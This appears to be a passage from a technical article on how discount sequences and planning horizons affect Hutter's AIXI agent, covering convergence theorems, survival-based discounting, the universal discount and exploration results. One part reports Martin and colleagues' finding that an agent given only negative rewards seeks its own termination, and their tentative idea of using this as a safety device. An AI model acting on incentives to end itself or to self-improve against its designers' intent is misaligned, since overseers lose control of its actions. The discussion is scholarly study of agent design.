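Increasing γ as the agent ages doesn't solve the problem either, because the discounting then becomes time-inconsistent. Hutter also mentions comparing finer terms of the limit when the leading terms are equal. In well-behaved Markov environments, the first term is the average and the second is the differential gain, so this method has the same difficulty when those limits don't exist.

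Researchers usually prove results about γ → 1 for ergodic Markov environments, where the agent can always get back to any state. Hutter objects that the real world isn't like this, since a robot that loses an arm may never get it back. Outside ergodic Markov environments, the limits as γ → 1 may not exist.

### When average and discounted value agree

Hutter's 2006 paper makes no Markov assumption. It compares two ways of evaluating the same sequence of rewards, each between 0 and 1. One is the long-run average U. The other is the limit of the discounted value V_k as the agent's age k goes to infinity, where V_k is the normalised value of all rewards from cycle k onwards. The discount sequence can be any summable sequence whose weights never increase.

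Hutter proves three results:

- If both limits exist, they are equal.
- If U exists and the quasi-horizon Γ_k/γ_k grows at least in proportion to age, the limit of V_k exists too.
- If the limit of V_k exists and the quasi-horizon grows at most in proportion to age, U exists too.

Quadratic and other power discounts meet both horizon conditions, so under them either both limits exist or neither does. Geometric discounting meets only the last result's condition, because its horizon doesn't grow. Near-harmonic discounting meets only the second result's condition, because its horizon grows faster than the agent's age.

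For each of the three reward sequences described above, the table gives the limit of the value if it exists, and otherwise the range within which the value keeps changing.

| Rewards | Long-run average | Geometric, γ = 0.95 | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | 0.487 to 0.513 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 00, 111, 0000, … | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 00, 1111, 00000000, … | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 |

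With alternating rewards, a geometric agent always gives slightly more weight to the next reward than to the one after. Its value is therefore 1/(1 + γ) before a 1 and γ/(1 + γ) before a 0, at any age. If the runs of 1s and 0s instead keep getting longer, they eventually extend far beyond the agent's fixed horizon. At the start of a long run, almost all the weight then falls on rewards within that run, whether they are 1s or 0s.

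If each run is one cycle longer than the last, the runs become very short compared with the time already passed, so a quadratic agent's horizon eventually covers many of them. But runs that double in length always take up a similar share of the horizon. At the start of a run of 1s, half of the remaining weight falls on that run, an eighth on the next run of 1s, a thirty-second on the one after, and so on, for a total of 2/3 on the 1s. At the start of a run of 0s, the same shares fall on the 0s, which leaves 1/3 for the 1s.

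Under near-harmonic discounting, the horizon grows fast enough to cover more and more of the doubling runs, so the discounted value converges slowly to 1/2. At cycle one million, it still varies by about 0.01 on either side of that limit.

The proof of the second result shows why the horizon has to keep up with age. Because the weights never increase, Hutter can rewrite V_k in terms of the averages up to cycle k − 1 and up to each later cycle. If all these averages lie within ε of U, then

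|V_k − U| ≤ (1 + 2(k − 1)γ_k/Γ_k) · ε

The fraction in the bracket is roughly the agent's age divided by its quasi-horizon. For a quadratic discount, the fraction stays below 1, so the error is less than 3ε. For a geometric discount with γ = 0.95, the bracket is about 101 at cycle 1,000 and keeps growing, so the averages no longer bound the discounted value.

Hutter also shows that neither condition on the horizon can be weakened. For every discount with non-increasing weights that violates one of these conditions, he constructs a reward sequence for which the corresponding result fails.

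The requirement that weights never increase is necessary too. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and the discount gives no weight to odd cycles, the discounted value is always 0 while the average is 1/2. A smoother example uses the weights (2 + cos(π√(2k)))/k², which rise and fall in ever longer waves. If the rewards alternate between runs of 1s and runs of 0s, with each run one cycle longer than the last, these weights favor the 0s, and the discounted value converges to about 0.18 instead of 1/2.

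These theorems compare two values of one reward sequence, so they don't imply that maximising the average and maximising a discounted sum lead to the same behaviour. The worker with γ = 0.95 gets an average of 5/6, while the worker with growing rounds reaches 1. Agreement in the limit also doesn't constrain an agent's early performance. A discount still matters to the choice of action at cycle 1, even if it makes no difference to the value of the resulting rewards in the distant future.

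### Hutter's conjecture

Despite the lazy worker example, Hutter suspected that letting m go to infinity is usually harmless, and he conjectured that it gives correct behaviour in "weakly separable" environments. In his original 2000 paper, he added that even the simple limit of the best action probably exists in these environments.

Separability concerns how far an environment's different parts depend on each other. Hutter lists several such properties, roughly from most general to most restrictive, and calls the more general ones weak and the more restrictive ones strong. He says he uses these labels qualitatively, so the conjecture isn't yet a precise mathematical claim.

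Letting the horizon grow to infinity is harmless in at least one case, when the environment is made up of independent episodes. If an agent plays one game of chess after another and no game affects the next, it only needs to look ahead to the end of the current game, and a longer horizon doesn't change its move.

The weaker properties on the list are more difficult. One is being "farsighted", which means that the best action settles as m increases. The worker's environment is farsighted, since the best action settles on work, yet the infinite limit fails. Hutter classed the example as not farsighted in 2000 but as farsighted in 2003. He suggests that it may violate some other condition for weak separability, because it connects days that are arbitrarily far apart. Anyone trying to prove the conjecture would first have to state that condition.

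AIXI also has to plan with the mixture ξ instead of the true environment. In 2000, Hutter could show only that the predictions of ξ converge for a limited number of cycles ahead, which an infinite horizon exceeds. He hoped that errors about the distant future would act like random disturbances, with less and less influence on the current action. He later reported that convergence also holds for an unbounded horizon, although it can be slow.

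Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, still expected AIXI to be essentially independent of its horizon, but said this remained unproven. He noted that m can go to infinity for some special classes of environments, but that the universal mixture belongs to none of them. He ranked AIXI's dependence on its parameters, including the horizon, last of 28 open problems in importance or interest.

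No one seems to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture since then. Later work generally avoids the question by using a discount. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) constructs a nearly optimal version of AIXI with an infinite horizon, but discounts its rewards. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* uses geometric discounting and describes the search for the right way to add up rewards as unsettled. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also starts from a geometric discount and discusses other discount sequences in an appendix.

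## Which horizons have been proposed for long-lived agents?

An agent with an unlimited horizon may work forever for a reward it never collects, so the designer of a long-lived agent has to choose a last cycle or a discount. Some proposals base the choice on how long the agent is likely to survive. Others try to make the agent as far-sighted as possible while keeping the sum of discounted rewards finite.

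### A known lifetime

If an agent will run for exactly m cycles, it should add up its rewards through cycle m. Hutter accepts this as the correct rule when m is known, but m is rarely known in practice. People often decide how long to run a system by watching how well it performs. The lifetime then depends on the agent's actions, so treating m as fixed misdescribes the problem. For example, an agent that expects 1,000 cycles might plan to spend the first 900 preparing, but its owner might switch it off after 50 unproductive ones.

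Lattimore and Hutter add that a fixed lifetime makes it impossible to study the agent's behaviour in the limit of unlimited time.

Hutter also considers an m that is very large but simple to describe, such as 2^(2^16), a number with 19,729 digits. With this m, the worker who earns l days of holiday by working √l days in a row would do best to work for about 10^9864 days before taking any holiday.

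### A constant chance of survival

Suppose an agent survives each cycle with probability γ, and collects the reward of cycle k only if it survives that cycle. It collects r_k with probability γ^k, so its expected total reward is

γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

This is geometric discounting. The agent discounts late rewards only because it may not live to receive them. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 in every cycle, its expected total reward is 0.95/0.05 = 19.

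Hutter objects that γ introduces a new arbitrary time scale, 1/(1 − γ). The objection is strongest when a designer picks γ for convenience. If the agent really faces a 5% risk of termination per cycle, the time scale of 20 cycles isn't arbitrary, but the designer has to know the risk, and it has to stay constant for the agent's whole life.

### An unknown chance of survival

An agent that doesn't know its chance of survival can average over the possibilities. Let θ be the probability of surviving each cycle, and suppose every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The probability of still being alive after k cycles is

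∫ θ^k dθ = 1/(k + 1)

and the probability of ending in cycle k, after surviving k − 1 cycles, is

∫ θ^(k−1) (1 − θ) dθ = 1/k − 1/(k + 1) = 1/(k(k + 1))

The second formula is the quadratic discount. However, the agent receives the reward of cycle k if it survives that cycle, so the right weight for an ordinary stream of rewards is 1/(k + 1). The quadratic weights would suit an agent that receives a single reward, r_k, in the cycle k in which it ends.

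The difference matters because the survival weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite sum. Half of these agents end in the first cycle, nine in ten end within nine cycles, and each ends eventually with probability 1. Yet with a reward of 1 for each cycle survived, the expected total is about 6.5 over the first 1,000 cycles and 13.4 over the first million, and it grows without limit. Mortality alone therefore does not guarantee a finite expected total reward, even if no single reward exceeds 1.

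The sum diverges because the uniform prior puts too much probability close to θ = 1. If the prior density is 2(1 − θ) instead, which makes near-certain survival less likely, the chance of being alive after k cycles is 2/((k + 1)(k + 2)). These weights add up to 1, and they are twice the quadratic weights, shifted by one cycle. A discount very close to the quadratic one is therefore a true survival discount under a slightly more pessimistic prior.

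Each cycle the agent survives is evidence of a high θ. Under the uniform prior, an agent that has survived n cycles has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of surviving the next one, and

(n + 1)/(n + h + 1)

of surviving h more. This falls to one half at h = n + 1. A new agent has an even chance of lasting one more cycle, and one that has survived 99 cycles has an even chance of lasting another 100. Survivors therefore have good reason to look further ahead as they age.

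Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, applied this idea to people and animals. The hazard rate is the risk per unit of time that a promised reward disappears. If it is constant and known, the reward should lose value exponentially with delay. Experimental subjects instead discount as though the hazard rate fell with longer delays. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out Sozou's explanation. If the hazard rate λ is uncertain, with density f(λ), one averages the exponential curves, and for a suitable f the result is exactly hyperbolic:

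∫ f(λ) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + κt)

The f that achieves this is an exponential density with mean κ. When κ = 1, this is the uniform prior again, because the chance of surviving one unit of time, e^(−λ), is then equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

Under hyperbolic discounting, people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days switch to the $100 once the 30 days have passed. An agent that is uncertain about its hazard rate has no reason to switch. If it starts with a uniform prior over that rate and survives 30 days, it has a 31/32 chance of surviving one more, so waiting for the $110 is worth about $107 and it still prefers to wait. The reversal occurs only if the agent discards the evidence from its survival and starts again from the uniform prior.

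*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) proves a general version of this result for a consumer who divides a fixed stock over an uncertain lifetime. If she updates by Bayes' rule, her choices are time-consistent exactly when her pure time preference, meaning her preference for earlier consumption apart from any risk, is exponential. This holds for any pattern in her risk of death over time (the hazard rate). She becomes less impatient about more distant delays if and only if the hazard rate falls over time.

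Halevy points out that the hazard rate for human mortality rises with age after childhood. He suggests that people may be unsure how frail they are, so surviving lowers their estimate of their own frailty. If this effect is stronger than ageing, the hazard rate they perceive can still fall. A machine's hazard rate may also rise as it wears, but the uniform prior leaves this out because it assumes a constant risk.

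### Missing probability as death

AIXI may already contain its own estimate of how long it will survive. The universal mixture ξ is a semimeasure, so it can leave some probability unassigned. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall

L = 1 − Σ_{x_k} ξ(x_k | past, a_k)

as the probability that the agent dies in cycle k. If the environment returns nothing, the agent has no new history to respond to and never acts again.

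Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave and where every reward is 0. Semimeasures can represent any sequence of death probabilities, including a known lifetime (all the probability disappears after cycle m) and a constant risk (a share 1 − γ disappears in each cycle). But ξ also includes environments that never end and give a reward of 1 in every cycle, so without a discount or a last cycle, AIXI would still expect an infinite total reward.

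In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give the example of a "perilous" environment, where the agent chooses between two actions in each cycle. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends before the agent receives it. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

An agent that always plays safe has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes the risk receives the reward of cycle t with probability 2^(−t), so its value is

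2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

In any single cycle, both actions have the same expected reward, since 2 × 1/2 = 1. An agent that looked only one cycle ahead would be indifferent between them. The risky policy is worse only because it endangers later rewards.

The example depends on whether the reward comes before or after the risk. If the agent received the 2 first and then faced the even chance of ending, the risky policy would be worth 4/3 and would be the better choice. The result would then depend on the horizon. With geometric weights, the risky policy would be better than the safe one if γ were below 2/3 and worse if γ were above it.

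**Negative rewards.** Subtracting the same number from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best. It can if the environment can end, because the value of death stays at 0 while the other values shift. In the perilous environment, subtracting 3 turns the rewards 1 and 2 into −2 and −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent prefers the risky one.

Martin and colleagues prove the general result for AIμ, the agent that knows its true environment. If rewards can't be negative, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death as soon as one is available. A designer can avoid this by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

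Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to terminate itself once it could, instead of improving itself further. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to terminate itself would be a significant design problem.

AIXI can never observe its own death. Suppose it is unsure whether its environment is risky or an otherwise identical one in which it can't die. Martin and colleagues show that surviving can only shift its belief toward the safe version. If the true risk of death is 1% per cycle, the odds in favour of the risky version fall to 37% of their initial value after 100 cycles and to less than a twenty-thousandth after 1,000. In the limit, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death along its actual history goes to zero, whatever the true risk.

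The uniform prior leads to the same kind of error, leaving the few agents that live longest under a constant risk badly overconfident. An agent facing a 1% risk per cycle has an even chance of lasting 69 cycles, when it estimates its risk at 1/71, or 1.4%. If it reaches 500 cycles, its estimate of 0.2% is a fifth of the true risk, but fewer than 1 in 100 such agents live that long. Lengthening the horizon with age is therefore reasonable given the prior.

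AIXI lowers its estimate of the risk of death only for risks that it has taken and survived, so it does not come to believe that it would survive every risk. If one action is safe and another means jumping off a cliff, it keeps choosing the safe action and never gathers evidence about the cliff.

In the perilous environment, this could change the agent's policy. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 that action 2 is dangerous rather than a safe way to get a reward of 2 every time. At those odds, it plays safe. If it had already taken action 2 twice and survived, the odds would be 2.25 to 1, and always taking action 2 would be worth about 1.08, compared with 1 for playing safe.

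The missing probability comes from programs that stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it matches an actual chance of death, and stopping may only be a defect in those programs as predictors. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. That probability could then belong to any continuation, and a cautious agent would assume the worst one.

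If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so this agent behaves exactly like one that expects to die. But in the perilous environment, the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever. One can also scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, a method due to Solomonoff. Each reading gives the risky policy a different value:

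| Reading of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| The agent dies and earns nothing more | 1 | 2/3 |
| Anything may follow, so assume the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Scale up the other probabilities to replace it | 1 | 2 |

Only the death interpretation favours the safe policy. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, so their alternative needs a further argument too. The universal prior doesn't determine how likely AIXI should think it is to die until someone chooses an interpretation.

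### A horizon proportional to age

Hutter also considers making the horizon a multiple of the agent's age k, either with a power discount k^(−α) or with a window of h_k = βk cycles. This avoids having to choose a time scale, such as m or 1/(1 − γ), in advance. He makes the same comparison with human planning as Legg and Hutter, that people seldom plan further ahead than their own age (β ≈ 1).

The comparison is informal and gives only an upper limit. A 20-year-old may well plan 20 years ahead, but few 80-year-olds plan for age 160, and the rising mortality that Halevy describes gives them good reason not to. The calculation with an unknown survival chance is a better argument. An agent that knows nothing about its durability except that it has lasted k cycles can reasonably expect to last about k more.

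Hutter treats the power discount and the window as qualitatively the same, but only the power discount is time-consistent. With β = 1, the window at cycle k covers cycles k to 2k − 1, and an agent using it fails in the game of growing offers, just as an agent with a fixed-length window does. If the offers start at cycle 2, the agent first plans to collect at cycle 3, then at cycle 5, and never collects.

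Hutter thinks a horizon proportional to age might serve every practical need, but he is uncomfortable with limiting the agent's foresight from the beginning. He also notes that β has to be close to 1, because a value such as 1,000 would be another arbitrary number that needs justifying.

### Near-harmonic discounting

An agent can look further ahead by using weights that are barely summable. Hutter calls both k^(−1−ε), with a small ε, and 1/(k ln² k) "near-harmonic". The effective horizon is about 1,000 times the agent's age with ε = 0.1 and about 10^30 times with ε = 0.01. A small ε also gives the first few cycles a smaller share of the total weight. The first cycle has half of the total under quadratic discounting but only about 1% under k^(−1.01).

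However, there is no natural place to stop. Given any summable sequence of positive weights, one can divide each weight γ_k by the square root of its tail Γ_k. The new weights are still summable, because

γ_k/√Γ_k ≤ 2(√Γ_k − √Γ_{k+1})

and the differences on the right add up to 2√Γ_1. But the new sequence shrinks more slowly than the old one. Applied to the quadratic discount, this gives weights of about k^(−3/2) and triples the horizon. One can then repeat the step on the new weights, so no summable sequence is the most far-sighted of all.

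### The universal discount

Hutter avoids this regress by considering only discounts that a program can approximate from below. Among these, there is a largest one, up to a constant factor:

γ_k = 2^(−K(k))

Hutter favours a "universal discount" over the other proposals. Under this discount, the weight of cycle k depends on the length of the shortest program that outputs the number k.

It is summable for the same reason as the universal prior. Different numbers have different shortest programs, and the probabilities of generating those programs by coin tosses add up to at most 1.

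It is the largest because any rival discount provides a way to describe numbers. If the weights γ_k are computable and add up to at most 1, one can build a code that describes k in about log₂(1/γ_k) bits. The shortest program for k needs at most a constant number of extra bits to run this code, so there is a constant c > 0 with

2^(−K(k)) ≥ c · γ_k for every k

A typical number k takes more than log₂ k bits to describe, so most weights are below 1/k. Every cycle k still has a weight of at least a constant times 1/(k log² k), which is close to the near-harmonic sequence.

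The far-sightedness comes from large numbers with short descriptions. Hutter states that the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. Suppose instead that, for some computable f, the horizon at every cycle k from some age k_0 onwards were at most f(k). Start at k_0 and jump repeatedly from k to k + f(k). Each jump would at least halve the remaining weight, so at most 2^(−j) of it would be left after j jumps. But a short program can compute the cycle reached after j jumps from the jumping rule, the starting point and j. Only j varies, and it takes at most about 2 log₂ j bits to describe. That cycle alone therefore has a weight of at least some constant times 1/j², which for large j is more than the total weight that could be left.

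So for any computable f, the horizon repeatedly exceeds f(k) as the agent ages. With f(k) = 2^k, for example, the jumps lead from cycle 1 to cycles 3, 11 and 2,059, and then to a cycle whose number has 620 digits.

**Imitating other discounts.** Hutter's reason for wanting such a long horizon is that the rewards can always shorten it. Suppose the agent uses the universal discount, but we want it to behave as though it used some other computable discount γ_k on rewards s_k between 0 and 1. In cycle k, the environment can give it

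r_k = c · γ_k · 2^(K(k)) · s_k

The inequality above ensures that this never exceeds 1. The agent multiplies r_k by its own weight 2^(−K(k)), which gives c · γ_k · s_k. The constant c does not affect which policy is best, so the agent acts as though its discount were γ_k. For example, if K(30) were 10 bits (an invented figure) and the desired weights were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the largest reward in cycle 30 would be c × 2^(10 − 30), or about a millionth of c.

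An environment can shrink late rewards but can't raise them above 1, so it can't turn a short-sighted agent with geometric discounting into one with quadratic discounting. Someone unsure which horizon an agent will need therefore has a reason to start with the longest.

However, the environment has to multiply rewards by 2^(K(k)), and no program can compute K, so a computable environment can't imitate any computable discount exactly. If it could, one could compute K(k) for every k by dividing the environment's reward factors by c · γ_k. The environment can approximate the discount by using an upper estimate of K, but this gives cycles with unusually simple numbers more weight than intended. For a geometric discount, the excess hardly matters at late cycles because the intended weights shrink much faster than the estimation error can grow.

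Oddly, the universal discount's weights can also rise again in later cycles, because a cycle's weight depends only on how easy its number is to describe, not on risk or patience. A typical number near 2^99 takes at least about 99 bits to describe, while 2^100 takes only a few more bits than the number 100 does. If offered a reward of 1 in either cycle, the agent would choose the later one.

Raising every weight to match the largest later one would remove the dips, but their sum would be infinite. Hutter's theorems connecting average and discounted value assume that weights never increase, so they don't cover the discount he favours. The results in *On the Computability of AIXI* cover this discount because they require only that a program can approximate the discount from below.

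### Where the count starts and how fast it runs

All the proposals use cycle numbers, so they depend on what counts as cycle 1. If a quadratic agent is trained for 1,000 cycles and then put to work, it starts work with a horizon of 1,001 cycles if the count includes training, but only one cycle if it doesn't. Two agents with identical memories could therefore act differently because their counters differ. A geometric agent with γ = 0.95 has a horizon of 14 cycles under either count.

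Under the survival calculation, the count should include every past cycle that gives evidence about the agent's chance of surviving the next one. Training cycles count if they exposed the agent to the same risks as its work, but not if training was perfectly sheltered.

Changing the length of a cycle causes trouble for different proposals. Suppose an agent completes one cycle per second, and better hardware then lets it complete ten. The geometric agent's horizon shrinks from 14 seconds to 1.4. Raising γ to about 0.995 would restore it, but changing γ partway through makes the agent's preferences inconsistent, unless the change was built into its weights from the start.

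Making the cycles ten times shorter from the start doesn't change a power discount's horizon in seconds, because that horizon equals the agent's age. The horizon of 1/(k ln² k) grows with the square of the age, so ten times as many cycles make it a hundred times as long in cycles and ten times as long in seconds.

A later change in speed affects even a quadratic agent. If the agent runs at one cycle per second for 1,000 seconds and then at ten, its horizon at the change is 1,000 cycles, which last only 100 seconds at the new speed. After another 1,000 seconds, it has completed 11,000 cycles and looks 1,100 seconds ahead, though it is 2,000 seconds old. The ratio of its horizon to its age approaches one only as the slow period becomes a small part of its history.

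With a fixed lifetime or a geometric discount, someone also has to set the time scale by choosing m or γ, unless the agent's actual lifetime or risk determines it. A power discount has no unit of time, but someone still has to choose its exponent, which sets the ratio of horizon to age.

With the universal discount, an agent's horizon depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory because its behaviour depends on this machine, and the universal discount adds another such dependence. Suppose a new machine needs 20 more bits than the old one to describe any number above 10. All the weights beyond cycle 10 then fall by a factor of about a million, so an agent in its first 10 cycles ignores nearly everything after them. From cycle 11 onwards, the factor applies to all the remaining weights, so it cancels and the horizon is the same as on the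 old machine.

Lattimore and Hutter see a practical advantage in choosing the discount explicitly, because the agent's controller can then directly adjust how short-sighted the agent is. Under the universal discount, the controller would have to adjust this through the rewards, without being able to calculate the weights the agent applies to them.

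## What does a longer horizon cost in learning and computation?

A longer horizon lets an agent prepare for later rewards, but it also changes how much the agent has to explore and how hard its best action is to compute. In some environments, it makes exploration worthwhile enough that the agent eventually learns to act optimally, while in others the necessary exploration takes up too much of the agent's life.

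### Measuring how well an agent learns

At any cycle, one can compare the value of an agent's policy with the highest value any policy could still obtain in the same environment after the same history. The gap between these two normalised values is what the agent loses by not knowing its environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, use the gap to define two standards for a class of environments:

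- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero in every environment in the class.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over the first n cycles goes to zero as n increases. Serious mistakes can then continue forever, provided they take up a vanishing share of the agent's time.

If chance is involved, the convergence must happen with probability 1. Optimality in mean requires only that the expected gap go to zero.

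Hutter calls an agent self-optimising if its value converges to that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. He applies the term mainly to Bayes-optimal agents, which, like AIXI, maximise expected value under a mixture of environments.

Regret measures lost reward without any discount. After m cycles, it is

R_m = (highest expected total reward over m cycles) − (the agent's expected total reward over m cycles)

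This regret differs from the one in the theorem on inconsistent discounts, which measured the loss from changing one's mind. A learner should have sublinear regret, meaning that R_m/m goes to zero.

Suppose one slot machine always pays 1, another always pays 0, and an agent plays the bad one only in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent loses only 20 rewards in its first million cycles, and its regret is sublinear. But with γ = 0.95, its normalized discounted value is at least 0.05 below optimal whenever it plays the bad machine, so it isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

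The asymptotic standards, unlike regret, don't count the reward an agent loses by falling into a trap. Once the agent is in the trap, every action is equally bad, so its policy is as good as any other and the gap between its value and the optimal value is zero.

### Stuck on the worse machine

Geometric discounting can stop an agent from learning, as a small example with two machines shows. Machine A always gives a reward of 1/2. Machine B gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, either 3/4 or 1/4, and otherwise 0. The agent initially considers these two probabilities equally likely and discounts with γ = 0.95. It plays B first because B has the same expected reward as A and playing it also provides information.

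Each failure divides the odds that B is the better machine by three. After three failures in a row, the odds are 1 to 27, a probability of 1/28. Suppose, generously to B, that one more play would reveal its type. If B is good, the agent gains 1/4 per cycle from now on, an expected gain of 1/28 × 1/4 ≈ 0.009. If B is bad, the agent loses 1/4 in the current cycle, which carries 5% of the remaining weight, an expected loss of 27/28 × 1/4 × 1/20 ≈ 0.012. The expected loss is larger, so the agent switches to A.

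Playing A reveals nothing about B, and under geometric discounting the calculation is the same at every age, so the agent never returns to B. If B is good, it fails three times at the start with probability 1/64, so with at least that probability the agent loses an average of 1/4 per cycle forever. As Hutter notes, raising γ makes this less likely but never rules it out.

Under quadratic discounting, the loss from testing B falls as the agent ages. At cycle 10,000, the next 100 cycles account for only 1% of the remaining weight. Playing B throughout them would lose about 0.0024 on average if B were bad, and would almost certainly reveal B's type. The possible gain is still about 0.009, so the test is now better than never playing B again.

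Hutter proved in 2002 that a growing horizon has this effect in ergodic Markov environments with finitely many states. The condition in Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is that H_k(ε) grows without limit for every ε, where H_k(ε) is the number of steps beyond which at most a share ε of the discount weight remains.

In such an environment, some fixed number of cycles is enough to learn everything to a chosen accuracy. If that number is 1,000, relearning from scratch would use up half of a quadratic agent's remaining weight at cycle 1,000, but only 0.1% at cycle 1,000,000. An old agent could therefore forget everything, explore again and still get nearly the optimal value. The Bayes-optimal agent does at least as well as this forgetful agent, on average over the environments it still considers possible. The true environment keeps a positive share of that average,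 so the gap between the Bayes-optimal agent's value and the optimal value in the true environment also goes to zero.

If the horizon stays bounded, Leike notes, a dogmatic prior can keep a Bayes-optimal agent from learning even in these environments.

### Exploring for as long as the horizon

In the class of all computable environments, no fixed number of cycles is enough. Lattimore and Hutter study deterministic environments in this class and deterministic policies. In one environment, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives slightly less, 1/2 − δ. One can build a second environment that looks the same until the agent has chosen "down" many times in a row, after which "down" gives 1. The agent can distinguish the two only by choosing "down" that many times in a row. Doing this once isn't enough, because the better reward may become available only later.

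With quadratic discounting, a block from cycle t to cycle 2t lasts one effective horizon. While the agent explores it, the gap in the first environment is more than δ/4 from cycle t to cycle 1.5t. Those cycles make up a quarter of the agent's life up to cycle 2t, so the average gap is at least δ/16. If the agent keeps exploring such blocks, its average gap never goes to zero. If it stops, it misses the better reward in some other environment. With δ = 0.1, exploring the block in that environment would be worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 for choosing "up".

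Lattimore and Hutter conclude that no policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal under quadratic discounting. Under geometric discounting, such policies exist. With γ = 0.95, a block of 90 cycles covers 99% of the discount weight, whatever the agent's age. An agent that explored for 90 cycles starting at cycles 1,000, 4,000, 9,000 and so on would spend less than 0.3% of its first million cycles exploring. The blocks would have to lengthen slowly to cover the last 1%, but their share of the agent's time could still go to zero. Lattimore and Hutter's agent resembles AIXI with an added exploration component.

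These policies cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discount, because the agent must keep exploring for long stretches, and during each stretch its value again falls below the optimal value.

Leike reports a more general condition due to Lattimore. A deterministic policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments only if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, so that H_k(ε)/k goes to zero for every ε. All power discounts fail this condition. BayesExp, which adds phases of information-seeking to a Bayes-optimal policy, is weakly asymptotically optimal even in environments that involve chance, provided the condition holds and the horizon never shrinks.

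These results are compatible with Hutter's because exploration takes different amounts of time in the two settings. In an ergodic Markov environment with finitely many states, exploration takes a fixed time, which is a smaller share of a longer horizon. A general computable environment can require exploration for a full horizon, however long the horizon is. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, each exploration then takes up a substantial part of the agent's life so far.

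AIXI doesn't meet the weak standard either. Hutter had conjectured that it would, but Laurent Orseau showed that a Bayes-optimal agent eventually decides its current strategy is good enough and stops exploring. In Leike's version of the proof, exploring means taking a detour without reward that lasts nearly the agent's whole horizon. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the detour grows with it.

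### Exploring at random

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues analyse an agent that explores by drawing an environment at random from its current beliefs, following the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then drawing again. They prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any summable discount, including the quadratic one.

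Randomness makes this possible because exploration can become unlikely without ever stopping. Suppose an agent explores the block from cycle 2^n to cycle 2^(n+1) with probability 1/n, deciding independently for each block. The probability that it explores in cycle t goes to zero as t grows. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, so the agent explores infinitely many blocks with probability 1.

Sublinear regret is harder to guarantee. Leike and colleagues' theorem requires three things of the discount:

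- Every weight is positive.
- The weights never increase.
- H_k(ε)/k goes to zero for every ε.

Quadratic discounting meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because H_k(ε) is about k(1/ε − 1), a fixed multiple of the agent's age. An agent with this horizon might repeatedly explore for a constant fraction of its life, and its regret would then grow in proportion to time.

The environment must also be recoverable. Suppose one agent behaves as badly as possible for t cycles and then switches to the best discounted policy, while another follows that policy from the start. Recoverability requires the difference between their expected future values after the switch to go to zero as t increases.

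A growing horizon makes recovery easier. Suppose a robot needs 20 cycles without reward to return from a bad location. The table shows the share of the remaining discount weight that falls on those cycles.

| Discount | Half-weight horizon at cycle 10,000 | At cycle 1,000,000 | Weight of 20 cycles at cycle 10,000 | At cycle 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 14 | 14 | 64% | 64% |
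| Subgeometric, e^(−√k)/√k | about 140 | about 1,390 | 9.5% | 1% |
| Quadratic | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 0.002% |

Geometric discounting meets the theorem's conditions on the discount, but it doesn't make the robot's environment recoverable, because the return trip loses just as much value at any age. The subgeometric discount avoids both problems. Its horizon grows without limit, but only in proportion to the square root of age. (The published formula for this horizon lacks a factor of 2, which doesn't affect the argument.) Leike and colleagues point out that with any growing horizon, a finite-state Markov environment is recoverable if some policy can always get from each state to every other, even if the agent can't observe the state directly.

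Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret, because it maximises discounted reward. With γ = 0.95, for example, the worker who saves up holidays averages a reward of 5/6 per day when 1 is possible, so the regret grows by about one unit of reward every six days.

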